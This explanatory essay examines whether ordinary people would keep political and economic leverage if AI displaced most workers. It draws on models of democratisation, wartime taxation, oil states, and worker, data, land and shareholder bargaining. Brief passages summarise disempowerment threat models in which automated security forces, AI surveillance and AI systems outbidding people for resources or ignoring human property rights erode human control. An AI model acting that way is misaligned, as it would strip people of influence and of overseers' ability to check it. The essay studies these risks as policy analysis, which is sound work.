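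Suppose average income is $100 a year, 80% of people are poor, and the rich receive 60% of all income. Each poor person then has $50 a year. If a revolt destroyed half of output and the poor split the rest, each would have 0.5/0.8 × $100 = $62.50, so they would gain by revolting. In general, the poor gain from a revolt when it destroys a smaller share of output than the share of income the rich receive.

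The rich could try to prevent a revolt by taxing incomes and sharing out the money. Suppose the highest tax they can collect is 50%, because people would hide their income from a higher one. That would raise a poor person's income to $75. But the poor can organise a revolt only now and then, perhaps in a slump or after a lost war, and when the danger passes the rich have no reason to keep paying. If the threat returns one year in ten, a poor person's income would average only about $52.50 a year, which is too little to prevent a revolt.

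The poor don't believe the promise because the rich will later have no reason to keep it. Extending the vote solves this commitment problem, because a poor majority can then set the tax itself and get $75 every year.

The model also implies that people who often threaten their rulers may be less likely to get the vote. If the threat returned in eight years out of ten, the promise would be worth $70 a year, and the rich could keep the peace without giving up power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, got a welfare state long before real democracy.

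Britain fits the theory fairly well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the reform bill of 1831, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Acemoglu and Robinson count the Luddite and Swing riots among the unrest that came before the bill, so the machine-breakers may have helped other people win the vote, though they lost their own fights and did not win the vote themselves. After the 1832 Act, about 813,000 people could vote and some 23 million could not. Working-class voters became the majority in towns only after 1867. Taxes then rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, although the First World War came in between.

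Acemoglu's lectures cite Aidt and Jensen's test of whether European countries extended the vote when revolution threatened. The lectures describe the evidence for this theory as supportive but incomplete, and mention a rival explanation by Galor and Moav, in which owners gained from extending the vote because they wanted a better-educated workforce.

AI would directly remove owners' motive for sharing power if they shared it to get educated workers. But if they shared it because they feared revolt, that motive would remain unless AI also made revolt less dangerous to them.

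### What AI would change in the model

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor have power because they can seize what the rich own, not because they can strike. Losing their jobs would therefore not by itself make them weaker, and it would give them more reason to revolt, as the second column below shows.

| Income of a poor person | Rich get 60% of income | Rich get 90% of income |
|---|---|---|
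| No redistribution | $50 | $12.50 |
| The vote and a 50% tax | $75 | $56.25 |
| A revolt that destroys half of output | $62.50 | $62.50 |
| A revolt that destroys 95% of output | $6.25 | $6.25 |

When the rich get 90% of income, even the right to vote no longer prevents a revolt that would destroy half of output, unless the majority can collect more than 50% in tax. To prevent the revolt, the rich would have to accept a higher tax or use force.

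The last row shows what happens if revolts become less effective. Robots might defend the data centres, or the owners might be able to disable the chips from abroad, leaving them useless to the rebels. A poor person then does better with $12.50 and no rights than with $6.25 after a revolt, so the rich don't need to offer anything.

Strikes make the promises of the rich more believable, because a strong union movement can threaten the rich nearly every year. If strikes stopped hurting anyone, people would be left with only a more dangerous means of pressure. If the threat then came in one year out of ten instead of eight out of ten, the value of the promise would fall from $70 to $52.50.

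Acemoglu's lectures add the option of repression. In the first column, the vote costs each rich person $100 out of $300 every year. If the threat of revolt comes one year in ten, repression would be cheaper than the vote, even if putting down each revolt cost the rich a whole year's income. In this example, an elite that could fully rely on its soldiers would have no reason to share power. Real elites often could not rely on them fully, because the soldiers came from much the same families as the rebels.

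In this theory, replacing soldiers and police would do more to end redistribution than replacing workers would. The pessimistic argument holds only if both groups are replaced, and forecasts of mass unemployment usually cover only workers.

### Mass war and taxes on the rich

Separate evidence links redistribution to the need for soldiers. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) studied two centuries of inheritance taxes and found little sign that countries taxed inheritances more heavily because more people could vote, but very strong evidence that they did so when they mobilised mass armies. Income taxes changed in a similar way. Around the First World War, the top rate rose from 7% to 77% in the United States and from 2% to 50% in France, according to Michigan Radio.

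Scheve and Stasavage think voters saw these taxes as compensation. The state had conscripted young men while the owners of capital stayed at home and often profited, so it seemed fair to conscript wealth as well. But governments also had huge war debts and may have taxed the rich simply because the rich had money.

Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, separated these explanations by comparing places within Britain, which shared the same national debt but some of which lost many more men than others. Tchaouchev located the homes of 839,626 British war dead and estimated the death rate among conscripts in 509 constituencies. For each extra percentage point in that death rate, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote in elections from 1918 to 1935. Members of Parliament from the worst-hit places were also more likely to support progressive taxes, and the link was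 strongest among Conservatives. Tchaouchev accepts that debt probably mattered too, but it cannot explain these local differences.

This supports the premise that states shared more when they needed soldiers, but it complicates the conclusion. By the 1920s Britain had sent its conscripts home and no longer needed them, but voters demanded compensation for a past sacrifice and got some of it. A study by Juliana Londoño Vélez, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015), also found that wartime increases in tax progressivity lasted after the wars ended.

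These wartime taxes on the rich did not last. EuropeNow's review of Scheve and Stasavage's later book, *Taxing the Rich*, says supporters of progressive taxes lost ground as the memory of the wars faded. Dorr and Shin (2020) add in *War, inequality, and taxation* that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it. Displaced workers could make a similar claim to compensation, especially if their own work had trained the AI that replaced them, but the owners would have far more to spend on resisting than most wartime elites did.

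### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the pessimistic argument to AI in a series of essays, *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and companies look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who holds power. Schools, good wages and unemployment benefits are partly investments that pay off when people are productive. The intelligence curse is the loss of the incentive to make these investments once AI can do the work. States would then get their revenue by taxing AI companies, and companies would trade mostly with each other and with states.

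The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be worse, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, while AI could keep improving and take over those jobs too. They describe the pull as strong but accept that culture and institutions can resist it.

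*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without human work. If AI does the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate steering also becomes weaker.

They argue that a state that taxes AI profits has less need of productive citizens. A government that relies on human police and soldiers cannot treat the population too badly, because its forces may refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow it. Automated forces would not refuse, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it grew. They also warn that if AI drafted and interpreted the laws, people might find it hard to understand their rights, let alone use them.

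Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well and still vote but have little influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A basic income could prevent absolute disempowerment for a time but still leave people with little influence. Their argument doesn't require a selfish human elite, because owners and politicians might hand over decisions to AI to keep up with rivals who were winning by doing so, and end up with little control themselves. Growiec and colleagues point out that redistribution policy becomes irrelevant in the extreme case where AI ignores human property rights altogether.

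Both works explain why governments might stop serving people, but neither measures how strong the effect would be. The closest real examples are states that already get most of their revenue from something other than their citizens' work.

### Do oil states neglect their people?

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its people's work. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for stronger security forces.

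Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. The Gulf monarchies might have been autocracies even without oil, so comparing them with other countries could mislead. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make a country less democratic.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to damage democracy only around the 1970s, when governments took control of it from foreign companies and kept much more of the income. If they are right, averaging over two centuries hides the effect. The dispute suggests that oil income is most dangerous to democracy when it goes straight to the rulers, so there is reason to worry about a government that owns AI as well as one that only taxes it.

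Welfare is a separate question from democracy, however, and it differs enormously among the oil states. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues are wrong to list Oman and Saudi Arabia, alongside Venezuela, as oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

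Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, arguing that rulers spend the money on welfare if they fear a revolt and otherwise keep it. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the country's south. In 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of spending on jobs, housing and benefits.

The Gulf states are also evidence that people can get a share even when their work is not needed. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work. They receive few of the benefits that citizens get, and the state can deport them. The economy depends much less on citizens' labour, but their political position secures them public jobs, subsidies and free services.

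Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people from a state with advanced AI, because rulers could detect plots early, use cheap drones against an uprising, and withdraw any concession once the danger passed. Early detection and drones would weaken the mechanism that seems to have helped Omanis, so the Gulf is only mildly reassuring about general displacement.

Norway is the most hopeful case. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and its people have some of the highest living standards in the world. But Norway had been a stable democracy with capable officials and honest courts for decades before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti, cited by Drago and Laine, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic avoided the damage. This suggests that today's democracies start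 with an advantage. However, Norway has only had to manage a windfall, which is easier for a democracy than surviving without its people's work. Only about 30% of its state revenue comes from oil, and Norwegians still work, pay income tax and can strike.

Alaska is an intermediate case. It abolished its income tax in 1980, and its voters have defended their oil dividend. In 1999 more than four in five opposed letting the state use some of the oil fund's earnings for its budget. Alaska is also part of a larger country that has its own army, courts and taxpayers, so an Alaskan governor could not simply stop holding elections.

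### What pensioners and children show

People can win government transfers without having a job. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work, and on children, who do not work yet. Public pensions alone cost roughly 8% of output in rich countries.

Pessimists can answer that pensioners and children are both connected to work. Pensioners paid taxes for decades, children will pay them later, and working relatives would have to support both if the state did not. Almost every voter also expects to grow old. People with severe lifelong disabilities are a better test, because many will never work. Rich countries support them too, though often ungenerously, but they are a small group, so supporting them costs taxpayers little.

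If AI displaced most workers, its owners would replace them as the main taxpayers. Workers accept taxes for pensions partly because they expect to receive one, but AI's owners would not expect to need a basic income. However, almost the entire electorate would be recipients. Pensioners have won a great deal with a minority of the votes, so a majority should be able to win more, as long as elections still decide who gets the money.

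Even a large group of voters cannot protect a payment if their government does not control the funds. From 2010 Greek governments cut pensions repeatedly because the country's lenders demanded it. Pensioners voted out a government, but the next one depended on the same lenders. A country that relied on foreign AI companies for both its tax revenue and its technology could be in a similar position.

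### Do votes and rights last?

Rights often survive the conditions that produced them, because people come to expect those rights, courts enforce them, and politicians who won office under the existing rules have little reason to change those rules. Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended its draft in 1973, but neither country took the vote away from people it no longer needed as soldiers.

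But both countries still needed their people as workers and taxpayers, so these cases test the loss of only one source of leverage. Governments have also often taken the vote away from people. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, and in 1850 it took the vote from 2.8 million men. Southern US states excluded most Black men from voting in the late nineteenth century, even though landowners badly needed their labour.

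Acemoglu and Robinson assumed in their first model that the vote, once extended, could not be taken away. In *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), they instead let the rich stage a coup if democracy costs them too much. The more unequal the country, the higher the taxes a poor majority will vote for, and the more the rich gain from a coup. Argentina had effective male suffrage from 1912, then coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976. If AI displaced workers across the economy, a country could become far more unequal than Argentina was. On this theory, its democracy would then be less secure when people most depended on it.

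The elite may not need a coup to block redistribution. Acemoglu's lectures include a model in which the elite can spend money to gain influence, for example through lobbying. A few owners with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of citizens who each have a little at stake. In the simplest version, the elite responds to democracy by spending just enough extra to cancel its effect on who controls economic policy. That result is too extreme to describe most democracies, and it changes if the elite's use of money is limited. The evidence on real countries is mixed. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, by Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, finds that democracies collect more tax but do not reliably reduce inequality after taxes.

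*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), a theory of why capitalism has survived so many predicted collapses, takes a more optimistic view of institutions. In Ova's account, elites adjust redistribution to provide just enough to prevent revolt. Finland and the United States had almost the same inequality before taxes and benefits in 2019, with scores of 0.512 and 0.505 on the Gini index, where 0 means equal incomes. After taxes and benefits, Finland's score was 0.273 and America's was 0.395. The scores before taxes and benefits depend partly on how each country organises pensions, but the scores afterwards show that similar market economies can share income very differently.

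Ova adds a reason why promises need to become institutions quickly. People get used to lower living standards, so their willingness to revolt fades. The time available is roughly:

time to adapt by half × number of halvings until the loss feels tolerable

If people adapt to half of a loss every two years, a loss eight times what they would tolerate takes three halvings, or six years, to become tolerable. Ova calls the welfare state a "commitment technology" because voting rights, constitutional rights and automatic benefits can keep a promise in force after that.

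Ova does not model unemployment caused by AI, and the speeds of adaptation come from happiness surveys, which may be a poor guide to revolt. But if the mechanism is real, slow displacement is particularly dangerous. When employers stop hiring instead of dismissing people, each year's loss may be too small to provoke anyone, however large the total becomes.

The theory also does not guarantee that welfare states will survive. Ova argues that redistribution needs constant political work to maintain, and does not predict stability if the wealthy capture the system so completely that it stops responding to threats. In that case the model predicts upheaval but not who would win, and automated security could prevent even the upheaval.

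### Would abundance make sharing cheap?

If AI made a country ten times richer, giving everyone today's average income would take only a tenth of output. Owners could pay that and still be far richer than they are now. Even selfish owners would gain little from keeping that tenth, so they might prefer paying it to living among desperate people.

Drago and Laine reply that neither greed nor competition has a natural limit. However rich they are, a state in an arms race or a company competing with rivals may want every available chip and power station. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems could outbid people for land and energy, which would make some necessities more expensive even as most goods became cheap.

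Foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much rich people share with those who have no vote in their country and little power over it. Donor governments gave about 0.3% of national income in 2024, though they could easily have afforded more. US output is about $90,000 per person, and the table shows what 0.3% of that would provide if AI's owners were equally generous.

| Output per person | 0.3% of it, per person |
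|---|---|
| $90,000 (today) | $270 |
| $900,000 (ten times as much) | $2,700 |
| $9 million (a hundred times as much) | $27,000 |

At ten times today's output, this level of generosity would leave people destitute. At a hundred times, it would provide a modest living, provided that rents and other essential prices did not rise too. Owners might well give more to their own neighbours and relatives than governments give to foreigners. But with abundance alone, owners could afford to share long before they were likely to do so, and people might have to live through the years in between.

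### Should redistribution become law before workers lose leverage?

Irwin and colleagues argue that governments should pass taxes on AI before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. Workers can still strike and armies still need soldiers, so people can demand more now than they could after AI has displaced most workers. It might also be easier to defend a law passed today than to pass a new one later.

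People have the most leverage while unemployment is low, but most voters then have a job and little reason to fight for an income without one. By the time they want that income badly, they may be unable to insist on it. A law that takes effect only if unemployment rises would cost today's taxpayers and owners less than immediate redistribution, which may make it easier to pass.

Passing a redistribution law does not solve the commitment problem, because a later government can repeal it. Americans pay into Social Security, the public pension system, throughout their working lives, but the Supreme Court ruled in Flemming v. Nestor (1960) that this gives them no property right to their benefits. Congress can cut those benefits at any time, and retired people's votes have protected the payments better than the law has.

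Constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws, but they can protect a fund without protecting the payments from it. Alaska's constitution stops politicians from spending the capital of its oil fund, but ordinary law sets the dividend. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. The fund stayed intact, but residents got about $1,000 each instead of about $2,000. A public AI fund could have the same weakness if the law protected its shares but left the payments to each year's budget.

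Redistribution might last longer if it gave people assets, as universal basic capital would. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that land reform and education can stabilise democracy because they are hard to reverse and because a more equal country needs less taxation afterwards. Education would lose much of this value if AI did all the skilled work, so people would need to be given shares, land or computing power instead.

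Pursuing redistribution is risky because the rich can anticipate it and resist. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that radical reform, or the expectation of it, may have provoked the coups in Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. In today's rich democracies, owners would be more likely to challenge redistribution in court, fund its opponents or move their companies abroad.

Later majorities could undo a settlement too, sometimes for good reasons. A law written in 2026 might tax the wrong companies or fix payments at a level that suited only the old economy. Making it nearly impossible to change would keep owners from undoing it, but would also keep voters from improving it. But voters could also decide to spend the fund's capital on themselves, or to exclude newcomers and people born after a certain date, much as the dockers and printers protected existing members at the expense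 of future ones.

Owners could weaken redistribution without repealing any law. They could press for payments that rose only with prices while output grew much faster, or for exemptions that gradually left little to tax. Few voters would notice a small change in a formula, but a sudden cut to their cheques would anger millions. If payments were tied automatically to AI profits or total output, owners would have to make any cut openly. Limits on political spending would also help, since in Acemoglu's model the rich keep control by outspending everyone else. Both protections depend on courts and officials who enforce the rules against the owners, and on police who obey the courts.

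## What leverage do people have besides their labour?

People whose work nobody needs can still withhold other things that AI companies want: land for data centres, text and images for training, and their money as investors and customers. The companies also still need a few thousand highly skilled employees, who might side with people who have less to withhold. As with a strike, the value of a refusal depends on who can refuse, how much it harms the companies, how easily they can work around it and whether better AI will make it harmless.

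### Staff of AI companies

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best AI researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. Staff say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. The company attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology, and the public backlash against AI had given executives a reason to change course anyway.

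In July 2026 employees of rival AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The letter was a poor test of the employees' leverage because their employers already agreed with it. It did not ask any company to slow down, and the signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a supportive statement from OpenAI.

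Google DeepMind is a better test of employees' leverage. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google did not renew it, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. In 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its AI for "any lawful purpose" on classified networks. More than 600 employees signed a protest letter, but Google kept the contract.

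DeepMind's British staff then turned to unions. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 98% of the union members who voted backed a bid for recognition. They want Google to restore its pledge not to build AI for weapons and to give them the right to refuse work on moral grounds. Google declined to recognise the unions in May but agreed to mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). On 12 November the unions asked a government arbitration committee to trigger a ballot (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026).

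Even if they win the ballot, the law may not help them with their main demand. The company argues that a union could negotiate only over things like hours and holiday pay (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). British law limits compulsory bargaining to pay, hours and holidays, and it protects strikers only if the dispute is mainly about jobs and working conditions. Researchers who struck over a military contract could lose that protection. But a new law has helped unions by giving them a right to enter workplaces, and Google has since let another union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

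A strike by researchers would disrupt an AI company less if AI could carry on the work without them. By mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). People still set the priorities, and they had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. One striker would stop 4.1 workdays of effort a day (their own plus the agents' 3.1) if the agents could do nothing without them, but only their own if the agents needed no help.

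Researchers may therefore gain leverage for a while, because the tasks AI cannot do hold up everything else, as lashing does in Rotterdam. But OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI already finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, although they fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involved in running models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR found AI capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).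 DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before the company can claim AI could replace them too.

The leverage of elite researchers is strong but probably temporary, and most other staff have much less. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. At Google, 4,500 workers petitioned for protection from layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026), which suggests that they did not feel irreplaceable. About 14,000 security guards who protect the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies authorised a strike in September, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). But the guards work for contractors, and a strike would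 not stop the companies' AI models from running.

### Data centres and the people who live near them

AI needs data centres, which use electricity and often water, and local governments can refuse permission to build them. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks local opposition, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. Delays made up most of that total, and some projects might have stalled anyway for lack of power or customers.

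Residents have won some victories against data centres. Google withdrew a plan for one in Indianapolis in September 2025, just before the council was due to vote. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, the next month because of local opposition, but it was already building a much larger complex in the neighbouring village. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer switched to a design that needed little water and carried on outside the city limits.

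A town can demand no more from a company than the extra cost of going elsewhere. Suppose a data centre would earn billions, but the next-best site would cost $80 million more. The company would pay at most $80 million for the permit, and nothing if the next site were equally good. Many American states offer data centres tax breaks, so towns often pay to attract them.

A state or national rule would leave companies fewer places to build, but it would also give more groups a say in the decision. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large data centres. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, partly because it made no exception for a project at a closed paper mill in a town that wanted the jobs. National governments can also override local ones. In 2025 British ministers approved a data centre at Abbots Langley, near London, that the local council had refused.

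The electricians who build data centres are scarce too, and they could hold up a project by refusing to work. But their unions mostly support data centres, which bring their members years of work. Agreements on big American building projects also usually forbid strikes. The electricians' leverage falls sharply once the building is finished, since a data centre needs few people to run it. Project Blue, for example, promised 180 permanent jobs from a $3.6 billion investment.

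Control over land may last longer than control over labour, because AI will still need land for data centres however capable it becomes. Residents can now delay these projects and sometimes force them to move elsewhere. To win a share of the income, they would need a law that applied the same terms over a wide area, and a government that did not override it.

### Withholding data

AI learns from what people write, draw and record, so people could try to withhold that material. *Data Leverage* (2020), by Nicholas Vincent and colleagues, defines a data strike as withholding or deleting data so that a company has less of it to train and run its technology. Vincent had earlier simulated such strikes against a film-recommendation system and found that large ones made its recommendations clearly worse.

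Small strikes do very little to a large language model. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that one part of a model's prediction error depends on *D*, the amount of training text, and is proportional to:

*D*⁻⁰·²⁸

If strikers withhold 10% of the text, this part of the error rises by a factor of 0.9⁻⁰·²⁸, or about 3%.

| Share of text withheld | Rise in this part of the error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
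| 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 90% | 91% |

The formula treats all text as equally useful. A small group could do more damage by withholding data nobody else has, such as hospital records of a rare disease. But companies already hold copies of most of the public internet, so a strike mainly affects new material.

The platforms that store people's work can also defeat a strike. In 2024 some users of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, tried to delete their answers after the site agreed to supply data to OpenAI. Stack Overflow restored the answers and suspended some of the users.

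Vincent and colleagues accept that a data strike's effect depends on how far regulation forces companies to delete or retrain their models. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Authors have also used copyright law to get money from an AI company. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay them $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies. But the judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so under that ruling an author could not have stopped the company from buying a copy and training on it.

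Data labellers, who write examples for AI and grade its answers, are better placed to withhold new data. More than 150 people who labelled data or moderated content for technology companies voted to form a union in Nairobi in 2023. But employers can often move such work elsewhere. Remotasks, a large labelling platform, abruptly stopped operating in Kenya in 2024. In 2025, during a dispute over pay and conditions, a contractor dismissed more than 200 people who rated the answers of Google's AI. Some of them believed their ratings were training a system to do their job.

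Doctors and lawyers who train AI are harder to replace but also hard to organise. A lawyer who does 100 hours of this work at $150 an hour earns $15,000, while any harm to the profession falls on every lawyer. A lawyer who refused alone would lose that money and barely slow the AI's development, since the company could hire someone else.

Employees could more easily refuse as a group to supply data, because the company needs data from its own workplace. More than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against a programme that records their computer use to train AI, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026). But refusing is too late once the model has learned the work. AI can also generate some of its own training data, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Data gives people some leverage now, but they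 will probably need legal rights over its use to win anything lasting.

### Pension funds and share votes

Workers own part of the companies that might replace them. In 1976 the management writer Peter Drucker pointed out that American workers' pension funds held at least a quarter of the shares in US business, and called this "pension fund socialism". But owning shares has not given workers much control, because fund managers cast most of the votes and have a legal duty to protect their members' financial interests. A fund that voted to keep unneeded staff at a company would lower its own members' pensions.

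Unions have used shareholder votes to seek information about AI. In 2024, investment funds linked to the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, proposed that Apple and Netflix report on how they used AI. The proposals won about 38% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix, which is high for proposals that management opposed. Both failed, and neither would have been binding even if it had passed.

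Outside shareholders at several leading AI companies could not overrule those in control, even with every pension fund on their side. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders together control just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's board. Selling shares in protest also does little, because someone else buys them. Refusing to lend money for new data centres would cost a company more, but only if most other lenders refused too.

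Savings could give people an income from AI, but most people have too little saved. About half of American families have a retirement account, and the median balance among those that do was roughly $87,000 in 2022. Withdrawing 4% a year would provide about $3,500. If AI tripled the value of those savings, the income would be about $10,400, or a sixth of a typical full-time wage. People who lost their jobs would also stop contributing and start selling their shares, and the buyers would get the votes that come with them. Shareholder votes therefore give ordinary savers little power now and are likely to give them less, unless a law gives savers more say or a public fund buys shares for everyone.

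### Customers

Martin Ford's argument that businesses need customers with money would give ordinary people leverage if nobody else could buy what AI produced. In this invented economy, output doubles while workers' purchases fall by almost two-thirds:

| Buyer | Before AI | After general displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | $55 | $20 |
| Owners, for themselves | $15 | $50 |
| Companies, for machines and buildings | $20 | $100 |
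| Government | $10 | $30 |
| Total | $100 | $200 |

Companies still sell everything they make, but they make more computers and power stations and fewer family cars. A supermarket chain would lose heavily, while a chip maker might see little effect.

The change would not be smooth, because a car factory cannot quickly switch to making chips. If many people lost their wages within a year or two, spending could fall faster than owners and companies increased theirs, and the slump would hurt most businesses. Owners might then support payments to the unemployed out of self-interest. This leverage would be greatest during a rapid transition and fade as production shifted towards what the remaining buyers wanted.

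Consumers can also boycott a company that replaces its staff. In April 2025 the language-learning company Duolingo announced that it would gradually stop using contractors for work AI could do, and many users threatened to delete its app. Its chief executive later admitted that the backlash had held back growth, but daily users were still up 40% on a year earlier. The sociologist Brayden King found that boycotts of American companies worked mainly by damaging their reputation, and much less by reducing sales. A boycott is harder to organise when customers can't see the AI, as with an insurer that uses it to settle claims, and people who have lost their income have little spending to withhold.

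### Would any of these groups bargain for the unemployed?

The people with the most leverage have mostly not used it to help those who lose their jobs to AI. DeepMind's union supporters want limits on military work, authors want payment for their books, and residents worry about water and electricity bills. These are reasonable aims, but none would give a dismissed insurance clerk an income. Many AI researchers own shares in their employers, so they could lose money if the companies had to share their profits. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter comes closest to helping everyone, since slower AI development would probably also slow job losses. Its signers, however, were mainly worried about losing control of AI.

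An AI company can also settle cheaply with a small group. If it spent $100 million to end a strike by DeepMind's 1,200 London staff, each would get about $83,000. The same sum shared among ten million unemployed people would be $10 each. Strikers who held out for the unemployed would have to turn down a large personal gain to win each of them an amount too small to notice.

AI researchers could do more for the unemployed by demanding a policy instead of money. For example, they could demand that their employer support a tax on AI or stop lobbying against one. OpenAI's researchers seem to have influenced its lobbying on safety in this way. A strike over such a demand would have less legal protection than one over pay, and a company that promised its support could withdraw it once it no longer needed the researchers.
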